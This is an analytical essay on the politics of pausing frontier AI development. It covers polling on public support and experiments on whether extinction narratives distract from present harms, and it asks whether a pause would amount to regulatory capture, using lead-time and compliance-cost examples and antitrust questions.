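In a reply to Christiano's warning about inoffensive chatbots, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper accepted the warning but denied that work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters is separate from work on near-term applications such as self-driving cars, recommender systems and AI weapons. He argued that harms short of extinction matter in themselves and that work on them yields tools that will be useful later. Engineers who want safe self-driving cars, for example, have to learn how to make a system notice and handle situations it was not prepared for. Laws on discriminatory AI establish what counts as harm and who can seek redress, and Casper thought that these laws and their bureaucracy could later hinder riskier systems. This last point is the most useful one for someone who wants a pause, because expanding an agency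 that already inspects AI products is easier than creating a new one.

Casper's other reason was that people who work on current harms and people who work on extinction have opponents in common, so they should be political allies. He thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that neglect of near-term work causes more backlash against alignment than inoffensive chatbots do. His evidence, mainly several conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed, was too weak to justify that confidence. He also saw "virtually no downside" in being more popular, which overlooks that new allies may drive other people away.

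A commenter on the post wrote that many who build AI regard near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so existential safety researchers would gain influence by visibly distancing themselves from those advocates. That is good advice for persuading engineers at a laboratory. But a campaign for a law has to persuade legislators and voters, and among them the advice applies mainly to conservatives who share the engineers' irritation.

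The dispute became public in 2023, when many critics of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter objected that it ignored existing harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the stereotypes that each side formed of the other. In these stereotypes, people in the "Ethics" camp care about bias, inequality and corporate power and think the technology is overhyped, while people in the "Alignment" camp care about extinction and treat the problem as technical. Actual views combine these positions in many more ways, and each combination has supporters on the political left and right. Both camps also worry about competitive pressure and unaccountable companies, and the argument that combines present harms with catastrophe rests on these shared concerns.

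People in the Alignment group generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents that humans cannot control, while people in the Ethics group think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups therefore still disagree about how urgent the problem is and which rules are proportionate. A coalition between them could agree on audits but disagree about a pause.

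*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects present harms to catastrophe without equating them. It argues that the harms of existing AI can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a society divided by AI-generated falsehoods might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work, so a campaigner can call the connection plausible but can't say how strong it is.

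### Experiments on distraction and framing

Critics often say that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a claim that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the complaint into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype then reduces attention to present harms. The first step is doubtful, because the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and the second doesn't follow from the first.

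*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments from 2024 on how such narratives affect individuals. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm and, in the later studies, how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

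The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

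One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whatever they had read.

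People can evidently hold both worries, so a campaigner who warns of catastrophe probably isn't drawing the public away from campaigns on present harms. But the participants came from an online panel and read five headlines once, and rating a danger higher is not the same as supporting a law. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result also leaves open what happens to funding, agendas and regulators' attention. A congressional committee has limited time for AI, so the two worries could still compete there.

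Advocates of a pause would find it more useful to test the reverse, whether reading about present harms makes people worry less about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had the group needed to test this, but they discuss only the effects of the catastrophe headlines, and they did not test a message that combined both arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a design that could compare arguments. AI experts read one of four texts, chosen at random: a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, an older warning about other technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news story that did not mention existential risk. A campaign could repeat this with voters and add a text that combines both arguments.

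There is less evidence on how messengers affect support. In a poll from late May 2026, YouGov (2026) showed Americans some of Pope Leo's statements about AI without naming him, and people who liked the pope agreed with the statements at similar rates to people who disliked him. The statements appeal beyond his admirers, but measuring how much his name raises or lowers agreement would require a poll that named him to only half its respondents. The same method would show how many Republicans turn against a bill when told that Sanders wrote it.

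In the YouGov poll, only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would kill all of humanity no matter who built it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Hugging Face intrusion happened between the two polls, but it probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Most people accept that extinction is possible but not that it is certain. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. A catastrophe message that covers bioweapons and cyberattacks will probably reach more people than one about rogue AI alone.

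### Three widely quoted polls

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill and released the results on 9 September. It found that 68% supported the bill, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams published these figures without the exact question or the name of a funder. According to its summary, voters judged a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so anyone who wanted only one had to give a single answer for both. Respondents were giving a first reaction to a friendly summary, since Sanders and Casar did not unveil the bill's text until two weeks later.

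In July the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds, in a large survey, favored a new federal agency to regulate AI and a government-designed safety test for models. Battleground voters matter to candidates, but they aren't a sample of the country, and "overwhelming" is the newspaper's word. Anyone who cites the survey should first check who paid for it, how many people answered and what the question was. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 people nationally whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI. 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, but 33% weren't sure, so a well-chosen question could easily shift the result.

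Quinnipiac's poll is the most clearly documented of the three. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the university's pollsters, working with its schools of computing and business, interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The 91% for guardrails combines 74% who think it very important that the United States establish them and 17% who think it somewhat important. Respondents did not have to give anything up for them.

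The 74% who distrust the leaders of AI companies include 45% who don't trust them at all and 29% who trust them "not so much". This result is better supported, because other pollsters got similar answers to different questions. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% have some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey for an advocacy group, found that 12% of likely voters trusted AI developers to prioritize safety enough and 70% did not.

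### How one ban won and lost

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how wording can change an apparent majority. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, using online panels that people join by choice, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, one of which was a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards.

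If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them chose the ban in only one. Their answers were consistent, because someone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no rules, would answer this way. Yet an advocate of a ban could truthfully report that voters favor it by more than three to one, and an opponent that they reject it by three to one.

A second pair of questions allowed a stricter comparison because both worded the ban identically. A local ban on data centers got 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centers with guardrails.

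The same pattern appears across pollsters, although their samples and dates differ. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found just under two-thirds of respondents in favor of an immediate pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, less than half that share chose stopping.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
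| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Support or oppose a pause combined with a superintelligence ban | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

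The AI Policy Institute exists to educate the public and policymakers about the urgent need for oversight of AI, according to its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. Its question described the standards attractively, as guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal acts with users. A plainer description of the standards might have narrowed their lead over the ban.

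Supporters of a halt can also fairly reply that voters may never get to choose standards. If Congress keeps failing to pass any, the choice is between a ban and nothing, and the ban wins. Representative George Whitesides complained to Newsweek that the debate in Washington too often takes this form and called it "a false choice", but that is true only as long as some bill with standards has a chance of passing.

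### China, economic cost and votes

Questions about China produce similar swings. Claims Journal reports that 69% in the Quinnipiac poll agreed that staying ahead of China is important. When Pew Research Center asked in June how important it is that the United States lead the world in AI, 43% chose "extremely" or "very" and 22% chose "not too" or "not at all". Most of the difference may come from people who think it somewhat important, if Quinnipiac counted them among the 69%, as it did in its guardrails result.

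Most voters still favor caution when a poll question mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% favored limits on rapid AI development, but that the prospect of China leading in AI could weaken that support. Choosing caution in such a poll is still easier than accepting that China will take the lead. A harder question would be whether people still want a two-year pause if it is likely to put China ahead.

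Poll questions also tend to describe the downsides of regulation mildly. Quinnipiac found 86% in favor of independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". But people who already think AI is moving too fast may count slower development as a benefit. In August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* offered a clearer trade-off. 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Even this question didn't mention possible losses of jobs or retirement savings. A University of Maryland survey on a treaty against autonomous weapons used a more demanding method. Respondents first judged the arguments on both sides, and 60 to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% still favored it afterward. If a majority still supported a pause after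 the same procedure, that would be much better evidence of public support than any figure in the table.

People can also support a rule without letting it decide their vote. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question includes a reason to support regulation but no other information about the candidate. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which doesn't show that AI would affect their own vote. A better survey would ask people to name the issues that will decide their vote and count how many mention AI unprompted.

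Politicians' behavior suggests that the choice depends on the kind of AI issue. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that possible Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's call to pause AI, while midterm candidates in both parties more readily took up ideas such as a pause on data centers. It cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed a data center in their own community. The pollster Adam Carlson called the Democrats' caution a "big strategic error". He may be right, since politicians can misjudge voters or worry about donors. But candidates who study their districts closely acted as if local data centers would move more votes than superintelligence.

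### Claims about public support that the data can bear

The safest claim is that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, Blue Rose Research (2026) at 57% in March, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) at 64% in late September. The share was about as high before the Hugging Face intrusion as after it, so the incident doesn't seem to have caused the worry. Claiming that Americans are hostile to AI would go too far, since Blue Rose also found slightly more people optimistic about AI's future (44%) than pessimistic (41%).

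Polls also support the claim that majorities of both parties are concerned about AI, but they don't support the claim that there is no partisan divide. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points between the parties on its main safety questions. But AP-NORC, which uses a panel recruited by random sampling, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Republican majorities on both questions are narrow, and a determined president could plausibly reverse them.

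The data also suggest that most people prefer binding safety rules to voluntary ones. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and the large Quinnipiac majority for independent standards is consistent with this. People also care more about keeping AI under human control than about competing with China. About 8 in 10 adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

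Most Americans would accept a pause over no regulation, but only about 20 to 30% choose to stop when a milder restriction is on offer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That supports slowing AI better than halting it, although people who want a slowdown don't necessarily support any particular way of doing so, such as a licensing system or a cap on computing power.

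People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the people who would regulate them. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

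## Testing whether a pause would serve the leading companies

In September, when the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slower development, critics asked what they stood to gain. The usual accusation is regulatory capture. The theory behind it is more than fifty years old and grew out of rules that kept newcomers out of a market while established firms went on selling. A pause on frontier AI could stop the established firms' work too, so whether it would help or hurt them depends on what it prohibits.

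### What it takes to prove capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, at a time when many economists saw it as the government's remedy for monopoly and other market failures. A government can subsidize an industry, fix its prices, hold back substitutes for its products and keep out new competitors. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Firms win such favors because each gains enough to pay for lobbying, while each consumer loses too little to fight back.

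In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained how such rules gain respectable support. His article's title, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, refers to laws in the American South against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

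In the AI version of the story, researchers who fear extinction are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because a leading AI company would have to obey a pause and stop its most important project, while bootleggers ignored the closing laws. Yandle's story also leaves open whether the Baptists were right. If Sunday drinking does serious harm, a closing law is good even though bootleggers profit from it.

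Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Proving it requires an account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry intended and plausibly caused the move. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation favors the industry but still does more good than harm. Strong capture would be a reason to reject a pause, while weak capture would be a reason to amend it.

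The hardest part of judging whether an AI pause would be regulatory capture is establishing what the public interest requires, because that depends on how large the catastrophic risk is. Two people can agree on every fact about company profits and still disagree about whether a pause is capture if one puts the risk at 10 to 20%, as Christiano did, and the other thinks it negligible. An accusation of capture therefore can't settle whether the danger is real, and people who make the accusation often assume that it isn't.

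### Lobbying for weak rules and for strict ones

Most people who write about regulatory capture in AI have Stigler's model in mind, in which established companies back strict rules such as licensing to block new competitors. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used a wider definition that also covers lobbying to weaken rules. They interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials toward some problems and away from others, and supply the standards and measurements that regulators then use. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that officials need in 9.

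The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that puts too much weight on some goals. Their answers provide an early list of the channels of influence, but the counts don't measure how strong each one is. The interviews also took place before any leading laboratory had called for a way to pause. Agenda-setting and control of information still matter for a pause, because the companies know the most about their own models and largely decide when to publish signs of danger. Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos in April 2026 gave officials information they needed, and it may also have made them more receptive to the company's call in June.

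*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in news coverage. The researchers compiled 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories from earlier research and media reports, checked the list on 25 articles, and then applied it by hand to 75 Reuters stories. They counted 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common categories were influence over how people discuss and understand AI, and evasion or disputed readings of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor laws. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

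The researchers urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they caution that their study does not measure how much of it occurs. Their count depends on which stories Reuters ran and how the researchers labeled them, and it misses any lobbying that no reporter noticed. Still, the common arguments are mostly ones that companies use to avoid rules, which fits what experts told Wei and colleagues. Companies less often ask for limits on their own industry, and one that does may be sincere or may have found a rule it can profit from.

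In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) explains how the same company could lobby both against regulation and for it. As an industry grows, it gains political power from its money, its workforce, public sympathy and where its voters live. The earliest companies use that power to hold off regulators. If later rivals with a different technology threaten to overtake them, the early companies can also lobby for standards that favor their own technology. Newcomers then have a reason to copy the leaders' approach, and other approaches go unexplored.

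This theoretical argument can be used by both sides of the pause debate. Today's leading companies could shape the terms of a pause to suit their own technology, but they also gain from delaying regulation, since Callander expects the industry to become harder to regulate each year. Callander also assumes that people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it. If a pause halted training but left existing products on sale, people would keep learning about those harms, and companies would keep earning the revenue that pays for lobbying.

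### How a three-month pause changes a six-month lead

The effect of a pause depends heavily on its wording, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of a follower, meaning the follower would need six months at its present speed to match the leader's best system. If a month of normal work is worth one point, the leader starts at 6 and the follower at 0. A three-month pause then begins.

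| Rule during the three months | Leader's position afterward | Follower's position afterward | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody may build systems above the leader's present level | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody may develop anything | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Nobody may release systems above the leader's present level, but companies may build and use them internally | 10.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

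A leader that asks for a ban on building systems above its own present level is asking to lose ground, because the ban stops the leader while the follower keeps advancing. The lead falls to three months, and if the ban lasted six months, the follower would catch up completely.

If every company freezes for three months, the follower still has six months of work to do to match the leader's present system, but it takes nine months to get there. During the extra three months, the leader keeps selling the best product, and more customers build their work around it. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported the fear that a slowdown would strengthen the leading laboratories while many others are trying to catch them. That fear applies much more to a general freeze than to a ban that binds only the leader.

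The lead can grow if companies may keep using stronger systems internally. The table assumes that the leader's unreleased systems speed up its research by 50%, so it gains 4.5 points in three months while the follower gains 3. To customers, the lead would appear to have halved, because the leader's product would still be at 6 while the follower's would have reached 3. That impression would last until the pause ended and the leader released what it had built. The follower might also slow down, since it would have no new rival products to learn from.

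The 50% speedup is an assumption, and without it the lead would stay at six months. The same speedup with no pause would also produce a lead of 7.5 months. If the leader is close to automating its research, even a general freeze would leave its lead a month and a half shorter than it would have been without a pause, and a ban above its present level would leave it four and a half months shorter. Critics can overstate what the company gains from a pause if they compare the result with today's lead instead of the lead it would otherwise have had.

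Real companies don't advance at steady speeds, and several compete near the front. A company about to overtake its rivals has the most to lose from a freeze, while one falling behind may welcome it. A freeze on training also leaves companies free to buy chips and hire researchers, unless the rule covers those too. The richest could use the three months to prepare a faster restart.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

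A pause may also come with tests, reports and inspections, some of which cost about the same for a large company as for a small one. If compliance cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.06% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 30% for one that takes in $100 million. A leading company could therefore support a rule it found burdensome, because the rule would hurt its smaller competitors far more.

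Comparing compliance costs with revenue overstates the burden on some young companies, however, because they live mainly on investors' money. If the smaller company had raised $2 billion, compliance would cost 1.5% of that each year. The freeze itself could hurt it more. With $100 million in yearly revenue and $1 billion in yearly costs, it would lose $225 million during a three-month freeze and have no better model to show investors at the end.

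Exempting small companies removes much of the fixed-cost problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal that a frontier AI law cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. One threshold in California's 2025 law is $500 million in annual revenue, and the hypothetical $30 million would be 6% of that. But a small company with generous investors could train a dangerous model, and a company just below the threshold would have a reason to stop growing. Exempting small companies from the pause itself would have a larger effect than exempting them from paperwork, because they could catch up while the leaders waited.

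### The free-market charge

Free-market critics accuse the leading companies of wanting too much regulation. David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, said, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." A Washington Examiner article that quotes him says Anthropic is trying to "pull the ladder up" by endorsing new liability costs, more disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* predicts that heavier regulation "would serve to entrench Anthropic while systematically undermining its competitors".

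In a 2023 talk, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley drew on Stigler to warn that regulation tends to protect incumbents. Around the same time, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed proposals to license powerful AI models. His objection was that if developers need permission before they build, those with lawyers and contacts in Washington will get it sooner, even if everyone who drafted the law meant well.

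The fixed-cost example supports these critics on disclosure, licensing and liability, but less so on a pause. A ban on systems above the present frontier would stop Anthropic from training its next model, while none of the measures that the Examiner article lists would. The critics' charge is strongest against a general freeze combined with costly licensing, because the freeze would preserve the leaders' position and the licenses would then slow new entrants.

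Some accusations of capture also lack the evidence of intent and causation that Carpenter and Moss ask for. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* describes a *New York Times* op-ed as Anthropic selling capture. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, the former White House officials who wrote the op-ed, want Congress to require audits of developers' safety claims by independent bodies under government oversight. Audits might well suit Anthropic, but a charge of capture would need evidence that the company influenced the proposal and that the public would lose by it. It is a separate question whether auditors can be independent when developers hire them.

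Wei and colleagues question whether accusations of regulatory capture are sincere when they serve the accuser. Sacks and Gurley made their careers investing in technology companies, many of which would gain from lighter rules. Their interests don't make their argument wrong, any more than Anthropic's interests make its warnings wrong.

Government limits have already hurt the leading companies. An account on the site of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, says Anthropic's flagship models, Mythos and Fable, were unavailable for 18 days in 2026. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Smaller rivals did not share these losses. However, Anthropic did not volunteer for its own, so the episode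 is poor evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic later described the arrangement as a possible "template", and a suspicious competitor could fear having to meet a standard that Anthropic had already met.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models fear that rules written around closed models will shut them out. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter that Microsoft organized on 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, the startup investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation. They argued that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them reduces competition and gives a handful of companies control over critical technology. They also argued that open-weight models let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and build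 safeguards.

The signatories also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is one way for followers to keep up. If the pause in the lead-time example came with a ban on distillation, the follower would probably gain fewer than three points in three months, and the leader would lose less.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position. Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with stronger models than America's. His statement addresses the accusation that Anthropic wants to outlaw its open competitors, but not the worry about side effects, because a rule can exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. For example, no developer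 of an open-weight model could fully meet the AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown requirement, because nobody can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

That worry does not depend on anyone's bad faith, so it is the most serious objection from this group. But developers can't recall open-weight models, which is also the main safety argument for restricting the most dangerous ones. Exempting them would leave a gap in the pause, while covering them would burden developers who may have no connection with the leading laboratories. The exemption would also help some very large companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that train open-weight and closed models. OpenAI added its name later, although its chief scientist, Pachocki, also signed the employees' letter of 28 July asking for help with pacing.

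Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to dependence on a few American suppliers. After the restriction of Anthropic's models, he wrote in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026) that countries "remain dangerously dependent on a handful of big tech companies". He has a commercial stake in this argument, since Cohere offers governments and businesses an alternative. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reported a similar warning from him a few days later.

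Gomez complained about losing access to foreign models. A general freeze would prolong the dependence he describes, because it would stop Cohere and others from building substitutes. But a ban only on models beyond the present frontier would give them time to catch up, so a company in Cohere's position has a commercial reason to prefer that ban to no pause at all.

The market may not stay open even without a pause. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a commercial AI industry that seems likely to become less competitive. Large technology companies control the computing infrastructure, training data, underlying models and distribution channels that newcomers need. If that forecast is right, a general pause could still protect incumbents, but blocking it would not be enough to protect smaller developers.

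### The charge from the left

Critics on the left mostly fear that the companies will get rules too weak to constrain them. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* says Amodei "wants what all CEOs want: to write his own rules". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. These critics could support a pause that Sacks would oppose, as long as the companies didn't draft it.

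The New Republic compares the AI companies with oil producers. Before the 2021 climate talks in Glasgow, a few European producers published fairly plausible plans to cut back on oil and gas, apparently because they feared governments might soon force them to. Governments never did, and the producers abandoned most of the plans. Even the greener companies lobbied throughout against laws they disliked. This suggests testing whether an AI company that endorses a pause in principle also supports an actual bill when one comes to a vote.

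A related complaint came in 2023 from Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She pointed out that OpenAI asked for regulation of artificial general intelligence or of models above a certain threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". Most versions of a pause would also apply only above the present frontier, so every product on sale would be exempt and the leaders would keep their current income.

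That exemption suits a rule aimed at catastrophic risk, but West's complaint is a good reason to regulate existing products as well. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues for doing so on competition grounds, because a small oligopoly controls the technology beneath a busy market in AI applications, and rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust suits afterward. Opposition to monopoly can therefore be a reason for more regulation, though not necessarily for a pause.

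Under a pause, the leading companies could keep their current income and still lose the growth that investors expect. The New Republic reported in June that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion before going public, and that OpenAI was valued at $862 billion. Investors who pay such prices expect much larger profits later. A credible pause should lower the leaders' value if investors think those profits depend on stronger models, but it could raise their value if investors think it would lock out competitors. Economists could test this by comparing how the shares of leading and trailing companies move in the hours after unexpected news about a pause, although the news would also change expectations about chips, China and the economy.

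### The antitrust exemption and the fear of a cartel

A pause that companies arrange among themselves also raises an antitrust problem, because agreements between competitors are legally suspect. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing. After Anthropic's call in June, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

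American courts have reason to be wary of agreements between competitors to hold back. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In a 1978 case, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay new models would have a better safety argument than the carmakers, who were delaying equipment that protected the public, but they would still have to explain why the ruling against the engineers didn't apply to them.

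A cartel could form under cover of a pause. Each company would skip the expense of its next model and go on charging for the old one, knowing that no rival would release anything better. Executives meeting about release dates could also discuss prices and customers. All of this could happen even if the executives were honest about the danger.

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the bill would protect companies that share information and coordinate defenses in good faith against defined security risks. These include theft and distillation by foreign adversaries, cyberattacks on frontier systems, AI-enabled weapons and loss of operational control over advanced AI. The senators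 say the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts.

Banks and Schiff presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, so it falls well short of permitting a pause. The passage on loss of control is broader, since it covers "coordinating responses" to that risk. Companies might argue that a joint delay in training is such a response, but an antitrust lawyer could reply that it restricts competition like any other agreement to produce less. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the bill whether the protection covers agreements on the pace of development.

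Google endorsed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Heritage Foundation and American Compass, a conservative think tank. This fits the combination of commercial and moral supporters that Yandle described, but it doesn't establish whether there was capture. American Compass's competition policy chair conceded that sharing information between rivals can create a competition risk, but judged that the exemption was drafted well enough to keep the risk small. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that legal protection would take away the companies' "excuse for staying silent" about threats.

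Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense policy bill. Legislators often use that bill to pass measures that might not pass alone, but this gives opponents less chance to examine them. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the companies, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership, so they object to the exemption rather than to cooperation itself.

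In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special antitrust protection. One answer it offered them was that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. If so, an exemption would mainly reassure nervous lawyers. That may still be worthwhile, since an article in Lawfare argues that the perception of a possible antitrust case can be enough to deter cautious companies from cooperating. The article suggests safe harbors for safety work, possibly modeled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

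Companies might need an antitrust exemption to agree among themselves to pause, but they don't need one to obey a law that orders all of them to stop. Agreements between companies are also the most likely to turn into a cartel, so someone who wants a pause but fears collusion has a good reason to prefer a statute.

### A checklist for judging a proposal

Both supporters and opponents of a restriction can use these questions to judge its text:

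- Who drafted it? Companies know things that legislators need, so their involvement is no proof of capture. It is more telling if a company's wording survives into the final text over the objections of people with no stake in the company, especially where it weakens a duty or adds one that only rivals would find hard to meet. A draft by legislators answers much of the left's charge, but it can still entrench incumbents by accident.

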